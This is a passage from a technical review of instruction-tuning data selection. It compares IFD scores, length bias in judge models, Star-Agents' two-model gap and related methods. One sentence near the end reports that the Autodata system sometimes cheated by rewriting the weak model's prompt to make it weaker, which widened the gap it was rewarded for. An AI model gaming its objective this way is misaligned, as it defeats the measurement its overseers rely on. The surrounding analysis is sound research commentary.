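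Selecting by IFD score worked less well with a larger pool. With the budget fixed at 10,000 examples, the average across seven tests fell from 38.7 to 35.8 as the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million. Ten thousand examples are the top 5% of the smaller pool but less than the top 0.2% of the larger one, so their scores are much closer to 1. One would expect such examples to include mismatched pairs that barely pass the threshold and responses that are equally predictable with or without their instruction. Xia's team also used an extreme cutoff, taking about the top 1% of OpenHermes, whereas Li's team recommends the top 10% as a safe choice. But the extreme cutoff can't explain all the poor results, because the selection of 326,000 did worst of all on the checkable tasks, and it is nearly 6% of its pool, close to the share that worked on Alpaca.

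A second explanation is that selecting by score favors certain sources. Ivison's team found that their IFD selections leaned heavily toward ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Selections by high perplexity leaned toward FLAN, a collection of older language tasks recast as instructions. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two sources, but its chart and its explanation of the AlpacaEval scores both fit ShareGPT for IFD.) In a dataset like Alpaca, with one teacher and one style, the examples are similar whichever ones are selected. In a mixed pool, most of the selected examples can come from the source with the most open-ended conversations, so the model trains on few of the short factual answers and worked problems that the other tests require.

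*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026), a separate paper from Xia's despite its title, makes the same diagnosis for difficulty scores in general. On text-generation tasks, selecting difficult examples always did worse than selecting at random. The paper attributes this to coverage, meaning how well the chosen examples represent the whole range of inputs. Selecting representative examples from clusters matched or beat random selection.

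Better coverage alone doesn't make IFD selection as good as random selection, however. Xia and colleagues grouped the OpenHermes examples into clusters and took the highest-scoring ones from each. This raised the average for Llama3-8B from 48.7 to 51.1 but lowered it slightly for Qwen2-7B, from 55.1 to 54.6. Both results are still below the worst random draw. They also found that the original IFD selection favored short instructions, averaging 42 tokens, and attribute this to the high perplexity of short texts. A simpler reason is that a short instruction contains limited information about a long response.

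### Do the judges just prefer longer answers?

Judge-model scores and results on checkable tasks probably differ because of length, since the IFD score and judge models both tend to favor longer responses. Ivison's team used the original AlpacaEval, which doesn't correct for length.

Han and Huang's experiments contain a direct check. Han and Huang trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the top 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 and of WizardLM by IFD, and reported AlpacaEval win rates with and without the length correction. Without it, the IFD selection beat the full dataset in all four combinations of model and data. With it, the selection won only one, Llama on Alpaca-GPT4, by 14.9% to 13.2%. On WizardLM, for instance, Llama's raw win rate rose from 6.0% to 6.3%, but its corrected one fell from 14.8% to 12.8%. (The full-data figures for Mistral on Alpaca-GPT4 are identical to those for Llama, which may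 be a copying error, so that comparison is best left out.)

A comparison with random selection supports the same conclusion. Fu and colleagues selected 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 by IFD, with GPT-2 as the scoring model, and used the corrected win rate. Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.2% when trained on this selection and 8.1% on a random one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 16.0% and 16.5%. With the judge's bias toward longer answers corrected for, IFD selection showed almost none of the large advantage it had in Ivison's results.

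Fu's team also tried simply choosing the examples with the longest responses. This reached length-corrected win rates of 11.9% and 19.2%, well ahead of IFD on both models. The correction is known to be incomplete, so some of the win rate may still reflect a bias toward longer answers. Tests with checkable answers don't have that bias, and on six of them selecting by length nearly matched IFD, averaging 59.3 to IFD's 60.0 with Llama and 70.3 to 70.5 with Qwen. Length also worked well in Xia's experiments, where selecting by length within clusters beat IFD in all four settings and gave Llama3-8B better averages than any random draw.

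Long responses may be good training data. They usually contain more explanation and reasoning, and they give the model more tokens to learn from, so two selections with the same number of examples can differ greatly in the amount of text. The human raters in the original study preferred the high-IFD model to the random one by 58 to 19, and they may have been right to value the fuller answers, since Alpaca's responses are often terse. But if length explains the benefit, examples can be selected by length without computing IFD scores.

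### The case where IFD wins on checkable tasks

Fu's results are the strongest evidence that selecting by IFD can beat random selection on tasks with definite answers. Averaged over six tests, IFD selection scored 5 points higher than random selection with Llama and more than 9 points higher with Qwen. Both gaps are far larger than the spread among random draws in Xia's experiments.

Most of this lead comes from GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems. Qwen solved 86.5% of them after training on the IFD selection, 33.1% after training on the random one, and 77.1% after training on all the data. Over the other five tests, the IFD selection led the random one by only 0.6 points with Qwen and 1.8 with Llama.

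The 2,600 general-purpose examples probably changed how Qwen answered, rather than giving or taking away half of its ability to do arithmetic. A model trained on short responses may state an answer without working it out, or put the final number where the scoring program doesn't check. The longest-response rule gave 84.6%, which also suggests that the examples' form mattered more than their difficulty. The improvement is still useful to someone who wants the model to solve math problems, but there is reason to doubt that the score found problems from which the model learned mathematics.

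Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RICO*, repeated the comparison on the original Alpaca with a larger selection (15% of the data) and twelve tests. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.0 with the IFD selection, again scored by GPT-2, and 40.5 with a random one. IFD was ahead by 8 points on the two tests of instruction following, IFEval and AlpacaEval, but behind by about a point on the other ten, which test knowledge and reasoning. Selecting the examples with the *lowest* perplexity gave a slightly higher average than either, 41.3, while selecting those with the highest perplexity gave a far lower one, 36.8. If difficulty made examples more useful, the easiest examples should not have scored highest.

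### What does selection cost?

The modest benefit of selection may not justify the cost of scoring the data. Diddee and Ippolito needed 855 minutes on a machine with eight GPUs to score Alpaca by the original procedure, at a rental cost of about $111. Training on the whole dataset took 120 minutes and cost about $16, so skipping the selection would have saved money.

Most of that compute went to scoring with a 7B model, in an implementation that took nearly a second per example. Fu's team scored a dataset of the same size with GPT-2 in about 12 minutes on a single processor. The compute required is therefore a fair objection to the original procedure but a weak one to the version that uses a small model for scoring.

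The computation needed for scoring becomes a serious problem again for very large pools. By the formulas Ivison and colleagues use, passing 5.8 million examples through a 7B model takes about 190 times as much computation as training the same model on 10,000 of them for two epochs. For a selection of 326,000, the ratio is about six. Any method that reads the whole pool, including RDS+, needs this computation. Even though RDS+ improved the results in their tests, it was a better use of computation than random selection only at budgets of roughly 326,000 examples or more.

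### Repairing the score

Several groups have kept the idea of the IFD score and tried to fix particular faults. T-SHIRT, the method from Fu's team, leaves out the tokens that the instruction hardly affects. It ranks every response token in the dataset by the size of Δₜ, the change (up or down) that the instruction makes to the token's log-probability, and keeps the top 50% or 75%. Its score is the perplexity ratio computed from those tokens alone:

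S-IFD(Q, A) = exp(−average of Δₜ over the tokens kept)

Suppose an instruction raises the log-probability of two tokens in a ten-token response by 1 each and leaves the other eight unchanged. The ordinary score is exp(−0.2) = 0.82, which looks fairly hard. Excluding the eight unchanged tokens gives exp(−1) = 0.37. The ordinary score obscures the instruction's strong effect on the other two tokens because it averages over all ten.

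T-SHIRT favors examples whose scores are steady, so it scores 30 slightly noisy copies of each example. It first keeps the examples with the highest mean scores, up to twice the selection budget, and then selects the half of these with the lowest score variance.

Together the two changes raised the six-test average from 60.0 to 60.9 for Llama and from 70.5 to 70.9 for Qwen. Each change on its own gave most of the gain. On Magpie, a larger and cleaner dataset, Qwen's average rose from 69.0 to 69.2. All of these gains are smaller than the differences between random draws in Xia's experiments, so they are weak evidence that the new score picks better examples. When Fu's team reversed their second step and kept the examples with the highest variance, the averages fell by 2.3 to 4.9 points, which is stronger evidence of a real effect. Examples with unstable scores seem to be worse for training,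 even if choosing the most stable ones adds little.

*Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024), by several of the researchers who introduced the IFD score, turns the ratio around. It measures how much the response helps a model predict the instruction:

reversed IFD = PPL(Q | A) / PPL(Q)

A low reversed score is good because it means the model can largely work out the instruction from the response. In this method, a teacher model rewrites existing examples, and the student's scores determine which versions to keep. A new instruction must have a higher IFD score than the old one, and a new response must have a lower reversed score. Selecting for high IFD scores can let in mismatched pairs, and the reversed score guards against them because an unrelated response gives no clue to its instruction.

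The two scores are closely related because the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between an instruction and its response is the same in both directions. For a model whose probabilities were fully consistent, the log of the IFD score would be −PMI/N and the log of the reversed score −PMI/M, where N and M are the lengths of the response and the instruction in tokens. An example can then have a high IFD score and a low reversed score only if PMI/N is small and PMI/M is large, so in this idealized case combining the scores again amounts to preferring responses that are long compared with their instructions. The reversed score may still add something in practice, because real models aren't consistent in this way and the wording of the prompt also matters.

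### Measuring usefulness directly

Two methods from 2026 test an example's usefulness directly instead of using difficulty as a proxy. Both put a candidate example in the prompt as a demonstration and measure whether it helps the model with other instructions. The hope is that an example that helps in the prompt will also help in training.

RICO measures this help on a fixed set of 1,020 assessment examples from three sources. For a candidate T and an assessment example S, its contribution is

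[PPL(S | random text) − PPL(S | T)] / PPL(S)

where PPL(S) is the perplexity of the response in S given its own instruction, and the other two terms put extra text in front of that instruction. The random text is meaningless and exactly as long as T. Yang's team included it because perplexity tends to fall when the prompt gets longer, even if the added text is useless, and without the correction long candidates would look helpful merely for being long. The final score averages the contributions over all 1,020 examples. Since this takes over a thousand passes per candidate, the team scored only a sample of the data and trained a classifier on 4,500 examples to recognize the best of the rest.

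With 15% of Alpaca, RICO's selection averaged 43.4 on the twelve tests, compared with 41.0 for IFD and 40.5 for random choice. Yang's team also had GPT-4 compare answers directly, and reports the results as a winning score, which is 1 plus the difference between wins and losses as a share of all comparisons. RICO scored 1.39 against random selection but only 1.08 against IFD. It also scored 1.39 against the low-perplexity selection, which had slightly outscored IFD on the twelve tests. Here too, IFD did far better relative to the other selections in GPT-4's comparisons than on the other tests.

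Han and Huang's method tests each candidate on instructions related to it instead of on a fixed set. It finds the candidate's nearest neighbors, divides them into clusters and takes the most complex instruction from each. The candidate's score is the average drop in these instructions' IFD scores, with more weight on instructions less similar to the candidate so that near-copies count for little. The method then selects the highest-scoring candidates, skipping any that are too similar to one already chosen.

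They compared this with IFD and three other selection methods, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. IFD beat the other three published methods, including DEITA, in all four combinations of model and dataset. With Llama on WizardLM, it also beat the new method, 1.19 to 1.17. Its results on checkable tasks were mixed. With Llama on Alpaca-GPT4, IFD had the lowest score of the five selection methods on both ARC and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. With both models, it beat full-data training on GSM8K when the examples came from Alpaca-GPT4 but lost to it when they came from WizardLM. Han and Huang did not include random selection, so we can't tell from their results how much of any method's success is due to the choice of examples.

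Yang's team also found that the examples RICO chose had slightly higher IFD scores on average than Alpaca as a whole, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). But with thousands of examples in each group, that p-value corresponds to a difference of only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. RICO's selection included many examples of medium difficulty and avoided the extremely difficult ones, which a ranking by IFD would select first.

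## How is the gap between a small and a large model used to choose examples?

The IFD gap is the small model's IFD score for an example minus the large model's. It would be wide for the earlier multiplication problem if only the large model can multiply, and close to 0 for the story request. So in principle, the gap can separate difficult instructions from those that merely have many good answers.

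In *Star-Agents*, Hang Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) use this gap to improve training data. They had seen models of 14 and 70 million parameters do worse after training on WizardLM's examples than on Alpaca's, and worried that some instructions were too complex for a small model to learn from. They assume that a stronger model gives any example a lower IFD score. If the two models' scores are close, they reason, the example is either too simple for both or too complex for both. If the small model's score is much higher, the example is hard for the small model but within the large one's ability.

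### Several versions of each example

The selection methods described so far keep some examples and drop the rest. Star-Agents instead generates several new versions, called candidates here, of every example in a dataset and keeps the best candidate for each. A dataset of 70,000 examples stays at 70,000, so there is no selection budget, and the method can't discard examples whose instructions are useless or hopelessly difficult.

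For each original example, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw several pairs of language models. In each pair, one model rewrites the instruction and the other writes a response. A few fixed "base" pairs take part every time, to guarantee a minimum quality.
2. Compute the IFD score of each candidate with the target model and with a larger model, and subtract the second score from the first.
3. Divide each gap by the largest gap among the candidates.
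4. Have a judge model compare each candidate with one from a base pair. The verdict is 1 if the candidate is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse.
5. Multiply the result of step 3 by the verdict, and keep the candidate with the highest product.
6. Use these products to adjust how often each pair is drawn in future.

In symbols, steps 3 and 5 are

gap score = (IFD_small − IFD_large) / max (IFD_small − IFD_large)

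final score = verdict × gap score

where the IFD score is the perplexity ratio, not the original loss ratio.

Zhou's team used ten pairs of models, ranging from Microsoft's 2.7B Phi-2 to ChatGPT, which was also the judge. The original data was WizardLM's 70,000 examples, whose responses ChatGPT had written. The team used no teacher stronger than ChatGPT so that the comparison with the original data would be fair.

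The instructions may not have changed in the experiments. Zhou's team writes that it kept WizardLM's instructions and had several models produce new responses. The sample it prints shows one instruction with five responses, and the judge's prompt has room for only one question. But the team gives the pairs names like "Mistral-ChatGPT", which suggests that two models were involved.

If the method changes only the responses, an instruction that is far too complex for a small model stays in the training data, and the method can at most find a more suitable response to it.

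### Four candidates

Suppose the instruction is "Why does ice float on water?" and four pairs produce four responses. The scores and verdicts here are invented.

| Response | Small model's IFD | Large model's IFD | Gap | Gap score | Verdict | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line saying that ice is less dense | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| A page of crystallography | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
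| An explanation of how hydrogen bonds hold the molecules apart | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 |
| A confident claim that ice floats because of trapped air | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The one-line answer is easy for both models and the crystallography answer is too hard for both, so each has a gap of only 0.02. The hydrogen-bond explanation is learnable and has a gap of 0.35, so it is chosen. With IFD alone, the crystallography answer would be chosen instead.

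The trapped-air answer has the widest gap even though it is wrong. That could happen if the misconception appeared more often in the large model's pretraining data, so that the question made the wrong answer much more predictable. The gap depends only on how well each model predicts the text, so it can't distinguish a correct response from a popular mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that bad data can have a high gap score, so they added the judge.

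But the judge has to detect the mistake. If ChatGPT judged both the trapped-air answer and the hydrogen-bond answer to be ties, their final scores would be 0.50 and 0.39, and the wrong answer would go into the training data. The prompt comes from the same software as MT-Bench and includes an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers. But in tests by Zheng's team, even GPT-4 was sometimes swayed by the order of the answers and sometimes misjudged their correctness, and ChatGPT is a weaker model. ChatGPT was also sometimes comparing its own writing with another model's.

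Whether a mismatched instruction-response pair is filtered out can also depend on which model scores it. The original IFD procedure discards examples that score above 1, but Zhou et al. describe no such cutoff. A response unrelated to its instruction might score 1.20 with the small model, which is above the cutoff, and 0.95 with the large one, which is below it. If pairs were judged only by the gap between the two scores, this pair's gap of 0.25 would make it look like a good example.

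### What makes the gap wide?

The link between the perplexity ratio and mutual information shows what the gap favors. If both models split the response into the same N tokens, then

IFD gap = IFD_small × (1 − e^(−d))

where d = (PMI_large − PMI_small) / N. This d is the extra information per token that the instruction gives the large model about the response, beyond what it gives the small one. For the hydrogen-bond answer, d is 0.53.

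The gap therefore can never exceed the small model's own IFD score. If the large model halves a score of 0.90, the gap is 0.45. If it halves a score of 0.30, the gap is 0.15, although d is the same. So when the larger model has a similar advantage on two candidates, ranking by the gap favors the one with the higher IFD score, while ranking by d alone would treat them equally.

If the amount of information an instruction supplies is held fixed, the gap is largest for responses of moderate length, whereas the IFD score keeps rising as responses get longer. Suppose the earlier instruction gives the small model 10 units of information about the response and the large model 20. The gap is 0.23 if the response has 10 tokens but only 0.05 if it has 200. One-word responses also tend to have a gap near 0, because both models give them tiny scores. The judge, however, may favor longer answers.

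### Negative gaps

The formula relies on the stronger model giving the lower score, but it may not. A stronger model also predicts the response better without the instruction, which leaves less for the instruction to improve. Suppose the small model has a direct loss of 2.0 and a conditioned loss of 1.2, and the large model has losses of 0.6 and 0.3. The large model predicts the response better both with and without the instruction, yet its score is 0.74 and the small model's is 0.45, for a gap of −0.29. *Superfiltering* also reports that IFD scores stay on a similar scale across models, so many gaps could be slightly positive or slightly negative.

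The formula as printed divides each gap by the largest gap for that example, which reverses their order when all the gaps are negative. If two candidates have gaps of −0.02 and −0.10, for example, their gap scores are 1 and 5. The candidate that fits the team's criterion worse gets five times the score, and the pair that wrote it gets five times the reward.

When some gaps are positive and others negative, a candidate the judge rejects can beat one it prefers. For example, gaps of 0.01 and −0.10 give gap scores of 1 and −10. If the judge rejects the first candidate and prefers the second, their final scores are 0 and −10, so the rejected one wins. The formula also divides by zero if the largest gap is 0.

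The program may well handle negative gaps differently from the printed formula, for example by setting them to 0. The paper links to a code repository, but in the conference version's checklist, Zhou and colleagues answered "No" to whether the code was available and added that they would release it soon. Readers therefore can't tell from the published description how often negative gaps occurred or how they were handled.

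Choosing a candidate doesn't require dividing by the largest gap, because dividing every gap by the same positive number can't change which is the largest. Anyone reimplementing the method can set negative gaps to 0, multiply each gap by the verdict, and choose the candidate with the highest result. The division only matters for step 6, where scores from different examples have to be on the same scale.

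### How the mix of teachers changes

Step 6, which the team call evolution, adds a small multiple of a candidate's final score to the probability of drawing the pair that produced it, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that ten pairs each have a probability of 10% and the multiplier is 0.01. A final score of 1 then raises that pair's probability to 10.9% and lowers each of the others to 9.9%.

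The method also stores high-scoring instructions, along with the pairs that handled them. For a new instruction, it finds the most similar stored instructions and draws some of the pairs from those that did well on them. It draws the rest from the remaining pairs to keep the responses varied.

Over about 70,000 examples, the pair "Mistral-ChatGPT" rose from 10% to 30%, while "Phi2-ChatGPT" fell almost to zero. Phi-2 is the only model in the team's list with no training beyond pretraining, so one would expect its text to often lose to the base pair's. The judge's verdicts alone might have been enough to remove it.

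### Results for Pythia-1B and Llama-2-7B

Zhou's team tested the method mainly on Pythia-1B, a small open model. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers on three sets of open-ended questions: MT-Bench, its predecessor Vicuna-Bench, and a test set from the WizardLM team. In this comparison, Alpaca's responses came from ChatGPT, the same teacher model used for WizardLM's data.

| Training data for Pythia-1B | Vicuna-Bench | WizardLM test set | MT-Bench | Average |
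|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 4.14 | 2.97 | 2.20 | 3.10 |
| WizardLM 70K (Evol-Instruct) | 5.07 | 3.55 | 2.56 | 3.73 |
| Random selection | 5.13 | 3.39 | 2.35 | 3.62 |
| IFD selection | 4.60 | 3.21 | 1.98 | 3.26 |
| Star-Agents without evolution | | | | 3.97 |
| Star-Agents in full | 5.93 | 3.90 | 2.69 | 4.17 |

The full method raised the average by about 12%, from 3.73 to 4.17. Most of that gain came from Vicuna-Bench, and the gain on MT-Bench was only 0.13. With Llama-2-7B, the average rose by about 9%, from 6.35 to 6.95, and Vicuna-Bench again contributed the most. The team also highlight gains of up to 40% in single categories such as Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Vicuna-Bench has 80 questions in nine categories, so each category's score depends on about nine questions.

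Longer answers may account for some of these gains. For one arithmetic question, both versions of Llama-2-7B gave the correct total of $12,000. The version trained on WizardLM's data answered in a 15-word sentence, while the one trained on the Star-Agents data used more than 90 words to work through the sum. A reader might well prefer to see the working, but the grades are not corrected for length.

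On four multiple-choice tests, where answer length can't affect the score, the Star-Agents version of Llama-2-7B averaged 56.3 and the WizardLM version 55.1. The gain was largest on ARC, a school science test, at 2.6 points, and practically zero on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The average difference of 1.2 points is within the spread Xia's team saw among random draws, although they used different tests and models. Zhou's team report no error bars for any result, so we can't tell directly how much the scores would change if they trained the same model again.

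### Why did IFD selection lose to random selection?

For Pythia-1B, selecting by IFD scored 0.36 below random selection and did worse on all three sets of questions. The random score of 3.62 matches the score Zhou's team report elsewhere for the pool of new responses without selection, so "random" almost certainly means taking one candidate at random for each instruction. They don't explain how they chose examples for the IFD baseline.

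If the baseline took the highest-scoring candidate for each instruction, its poor result is easy to explain. The highest-scoring response would often be off topic or misread the question, especially when some of the responses came from weak models. The IFD score was designed to compare different examples in one dataset, and its tendency to favor faulty responses is most harmful when it is used to compare versions of the same example. If the baseline instead kept only a high-scoring part of the dataset, the model also trained on fewer examples, so the comparison with random selection isn't fair.

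In *InstructDiff* (2026), Superfiltering, which selects by IFD with a small scoring model, also did worse than random selection at a budget of 10%. It averaged 6.61 on general instruction following, compared with 7.20 for random selection. On math the difference was small, 27.5 compared with 27.9.

### What the ablation leaves open

An ablation removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. In the ablation by Zhou's team, Pythia-1B scored 3.62 when trained on random candidates, 3.97 when trained on candidates chosen by the final score but with all pairs equally likely, and 4.17 with evolution as well. Choosing among the candidates therefore added 0.35, and evolution added another 0.20. The random candidates did worse than the original data, which scored 3.73, and the team attribute this to low-quality responses from some of the models.

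The 0.35 can't be attributed to the gap or the judge separately, because no version of the method used only one of them. The judge could plausibly account for all of it. In a pool that mixes ChatGPT and Phi-2 responses, discarding those that lose to a base response should help even without IFD scores. Choosing the best of several answers could also improve on the original data, which had only one ChatGPT answer per instruction. It is equally possible that the gap contributed a good deal. Training one model on candidates chosen by the judge alone and another on candidates chosen by the gap alone would test this.

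The comparison with IFD selection also mixes the effect of the gap with the effects of evolution and the judge. Zhou's team credit their "dual-model selection strategy" with leads of more than 0.5 over random selection and about 0.9 over IFD. Both figures use the full method's score of 4.17, which includes the benefit of evolution. Without evolution, the leads are 0.35 and 0.71. As far as the paper describes it, the IFD baseline had no judge to reject bad responses, so even the 0.71 lead comes from comparing a gap plus a judge with an IFD score alone. Multiplying the ordinary IFD score by the judge's verdicts would have shown what the second model adds.

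Evolution is also hard to interpret because it changes which models write the candidates, so it improves the pool as well as the choice from it. If the best pair writes 30% of the candidates instead of 10%, even a random choice should give better data. The simplest alternative, having the best pair write every response, might have done as well, but the team doesn't report that comparison.

The reported tests also don't match the problem that motivated the gap. The team preferred a gap to a plain difficulty score because complex examples had harmed the models with 14 and 70 million parameters. Pythia-1B and Llama-2-7B had no such trouble and did much better with WizardLM's complex examples than with Alpaca's, scoring 3.73 against 3.10 and 6.35 against 5.01, respectively. The team reports no results for the tiny models trained on the Star-Agents data, although a limit on difficulty should have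 helped those models most.

### The unnamed model and the cost

The small model in the gap is the target model, but neither the paper nor the conference slides by Zhou and colleagues name the larger one, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Using a 70B model instead of a 7B model as the larger one would change which examples count as "within reach", and a chat model might score responses differently from a model with pretraining only. The choice matters particularly when the target is Llama-2-7B, because the larger model would then need more than 7B parameters. If the two models came from different families, they might split the same response into different numbers of tokens, and their average losses per token would not be comparable.

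The method takes a lot of compute compared with ordinary selection. Zhou's team estimate that having ten models respond to all 70,000 instructions would take 2.8 × 10¹⁸ multiply-add operations, and that drawing only five models for each instruction halves this. The estimate covers generating the responses but not scoring or judging them. With five responses per instruction, there are 350,000 candidates, and each needs four passes to compute its two IFD scores. The judge must also compare every candidate except the base responses. The method doesn't reduce training time, because the dataset stays the same size.

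### Later work

No later study seems to have tested the IFD gap by itself, but some later work addresses the same problem in other ways. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) also observes that overly difficult instructions can raise the IFD score while the trained model gets worse. Its proposed remedy, which needs no second model, is to include the instruction's perplexity in the IFD formula so that the score accounts for the instruction's complexity.

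The method closest to the gap compares what two models can do instead of what they can predict. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) have a language model write questions from a source document, along with criteria for grading the answers. A weak model with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion both answer each question several times, and a judge grades the answers. For questions about computer science papers, they accept a question only if the strong model averages at least 65%, the weak model averages less than 50%, and the difference is at least 20 points. If a question fails, the system tries again from a different angle. Accepted questions took 6.6 rounds on average, and four out of five failed rounds failed because the question was too easy.

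Grading the answers works for open-ended tasks because a story that differs from the one in the dataset can still get full marks. Requiring a minimum score from the strong model also rules out questions that are too hard for both models, which the gap alone would do only indirectly.

Kulikov and colleagues, however, train with reinforcement learning rather than instruction tuning. The weak model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better-graded ones more likely, so the model never imitates another model's responses.

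With ordinary prompting, the two models scored almost the same on the computer science questions, 68% and 70%. On the accepted questions, the gap was 31 points. The weak model scored 37% on held-out questions of this kind before training, 50% after training on 1,300 ordinary questions, and 63% after training on 1,300 accepted ones. On held-out ordinary questions, it scored 73% after training on ordinary questions and 77% after training on accepted ones.

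For questions about legal documents, the gap narrowed instead. Ordinary prompting gave a gap of 56 points, because the weak model scored only 16% and many of its attempts scored zero. When every attempt at a question scores zero, this kind of training has no better answer to reinforce. So the team used a judge, instead of fixed thresholds, to decide whether the weak model could learn from each question. The weak model scored 28% on the accepted questions, and the gap fell to 42 points. The model trained on these questions still did better on an outside legal test graded by GPT-5, scoring 44% compared with 38% for the one trained on the original questions.

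A rule that always picks the candidate with the widest gap, as Star-Agents does, would tend to prefer the questions that turned out worse. The evidence is confounded, because the accepted legal questions were also much shorter than the originals and so closer in form to the test questions. Still, the two experiments together suggest that a wide gap is useful only if the weak model sometimes succeeds.

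A gap can also widen for reasons unrelated to the question. Meta's *Autodata* post of April 2026, the project's first write-up, reported that the system sometimes cheated by changing the weak model's prompt to tell it to be weak. Star-Agents prevents this because its candidates can't alter the models that score them. But its evolution step rewards whichever pairs produce wide gaps, so a pair whose phrasing is unfamiliar to the small model would gain as much as one that wrote more instructive responses.

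## Do small and large models agree on which examples are hard?

The gap between two models' IFD scores is informative only where the models disagree. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues measured how closely small and large models agree. They hoped for agreement because they wanted a small model to score the data in place of a large one, which works best when the two rank the examples alike.

The table compares how LLaMA2-7B and four smaller models rank the examples in three datasets. Each cell gives a smaller model's Spearman rank correlation with LLaMA2-7B, then the share of the top 5% that the two models have in common. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their examples.

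| Smaller model | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 | WizardLM 70K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.68, 28% | 0.79, 24% | 0.80, 42% |
| GPT-2-large (774M) | 0.68, 26% | 0.82, 21% | 0.85, 44% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5B) | 0.69, 27% | 0.82, 18% | 0.86, 44% |
| GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 0.80, 38% | 0.88, 33% | 0.89, 52% |

The correlations are high but don't depend much on model size. Within the GPT-2 family, a twelvefold increase in size hardly changed the agreement on Alpaca. GPT-Neo is slightly smaller than GPT-2-XL but agrees more with LLaMA2-7B on all three datasets, perhaps because of its pretraining data.

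The models agree much less about the top 5%, which a selection rule would keep. If two scores were jointly normal with a rank correlation of 0.8, about half of their top 5% would overlap. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B share 42% on WizardLM and only 24% on Alpaca-GPT4. The cutoff at 1 may explain some of the shortfall, because an example that scores 0.99 with one model and 1.01 with the other is among the hardest for the first but excluded for the second.

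Li's team suggest that models of different sizes agree because they learn from similar text. They may also agree because both scores depend on the same features of the response, such as its length and open-endedness. In that case, two models could agree closely without either measuring difficulty. Comparing only examples of similar length and type would show how much agreement remains, but the team doesn't report this comparison.

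### Learning percentage

Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, found similar agreement with a different measure of difficulty, based on how early in training a model learns each example. The learning percentage is the share of the total drop in an example's perplexity that happens in a given epoch:

LP(i) = (Pᵢ₋₁ − Pᵢ) / (P₀ − Pₙ)

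P₀ is the perplexity before training, Pᵢ is the perplexity after epoch i, and n is the number of epochs. If an example's perplexity starts at 8, falls to 6 in the first epoch and ends at 3, LP(1) is (8 − 6)/(8 − 3), or 0.4. Neural networks tend to learn easy examples first, so an example with a low LP(1) counts as hard. The method groups similar examples into clusters and keeps the examples with the lowest LP(1) in each cluster.

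Mekala's team compared rankings by Kendall's tau, which looks at examples two at a time. A tau of 0.52 means that two models put about 76% of pairs in the same order. That was the agreement on Alpaca between the 350M and 13B versions of OPT, a family of models from Meta. It rose to 0.69 for the 6.7B version, and to 0.78 between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. (Tau usually comes out lower than Spearman's correlation. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.52 corresponds to about 0.71, close to the figure for GPT-2 on Alpaca.)

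The team then trained OPT-13B on examples chosen with the 350M model, which is 37 times smaller. Its average win rate was 1.4 points lower than with examples chosen using the 13B model itself, and the difference disappeared when a 2.7B model was used instead. In one test, Llama-2-13B did 4 points better when trained on 10% of Alpaca chosen with the 7B model than on its own selection. The models again agreed less at small data budgets, for which the team recommends a scoring model of at least 2.7B.

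These win rates may partly reflect response length, since the judge was GPT-3.5 and responses in the hardest 1% of Alpaca averaged 547 characters, against 270 for the whole dataset. This 1%, which was hard for both small and large models, also contained more errors. The team read 250 of these examples and found six faulty ones, or 2.4%, while a manual cleanup of all of Alpaca had removed 0.47%.

The learning percentage also doesn't measure how much a model learns from an example. If the perplexity falls from 8 to 7.9, 7.8 and 7.7 over three epochs, the model has learned almost nothing, but LP(1) is one third. LP(1) is also one third if the perplexity falls from 8 to 6, 4 and 2.

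### Does the same data help both models?

Two models could agree about difficulty and still benefit from different data. Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-2's choices help larger models by training LLaMA2-7B, which is more than 50 times the size of GPT-2, on the 5% of Alpaca that GPT-2 scored highest. GPT-4 preferred this model to one trained on all of Alpaca, with a winning score of 1.13, where 1 means a tie. A random 5% scored 0.94. LLaMA2-13B, more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, did about as well with GPT-2's choices, at 1.17. Human raters also preferred the 7B model trained on the selection, by 50 wins to 32, but on Alpaca-GPT4 they were split 49 to 46. Fu and colleagues also used GPT-2 to score examples, and the advantage over random selection nearly vanished after a correction for length. So GPT-2 can select data in place of a larger model, but its selections probably also teach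 the larger model to favor long responses.

Pretraining experiments provide evidence that doesn't depend on judges. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. They checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for a model with 760 million parameters. The losses of a 57M model, trained with 175 times less compute, were generally highly correlated with the larger model's, even on tests where the small model did no better than guessing. With a 40M model, the correlation broke down on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA, but not on the other four. Agreement on individual test items also varied. It was close for most items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and weaker on SQuAD.

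They also used small models to select pretraining data, with a method that estimates how much each training example lowers the loss on a target task. Whichever model selected the data, the 760M model did much better with it than with random data. The benefit began to shrink once the selecting model used only a quarter of the large model's compute.

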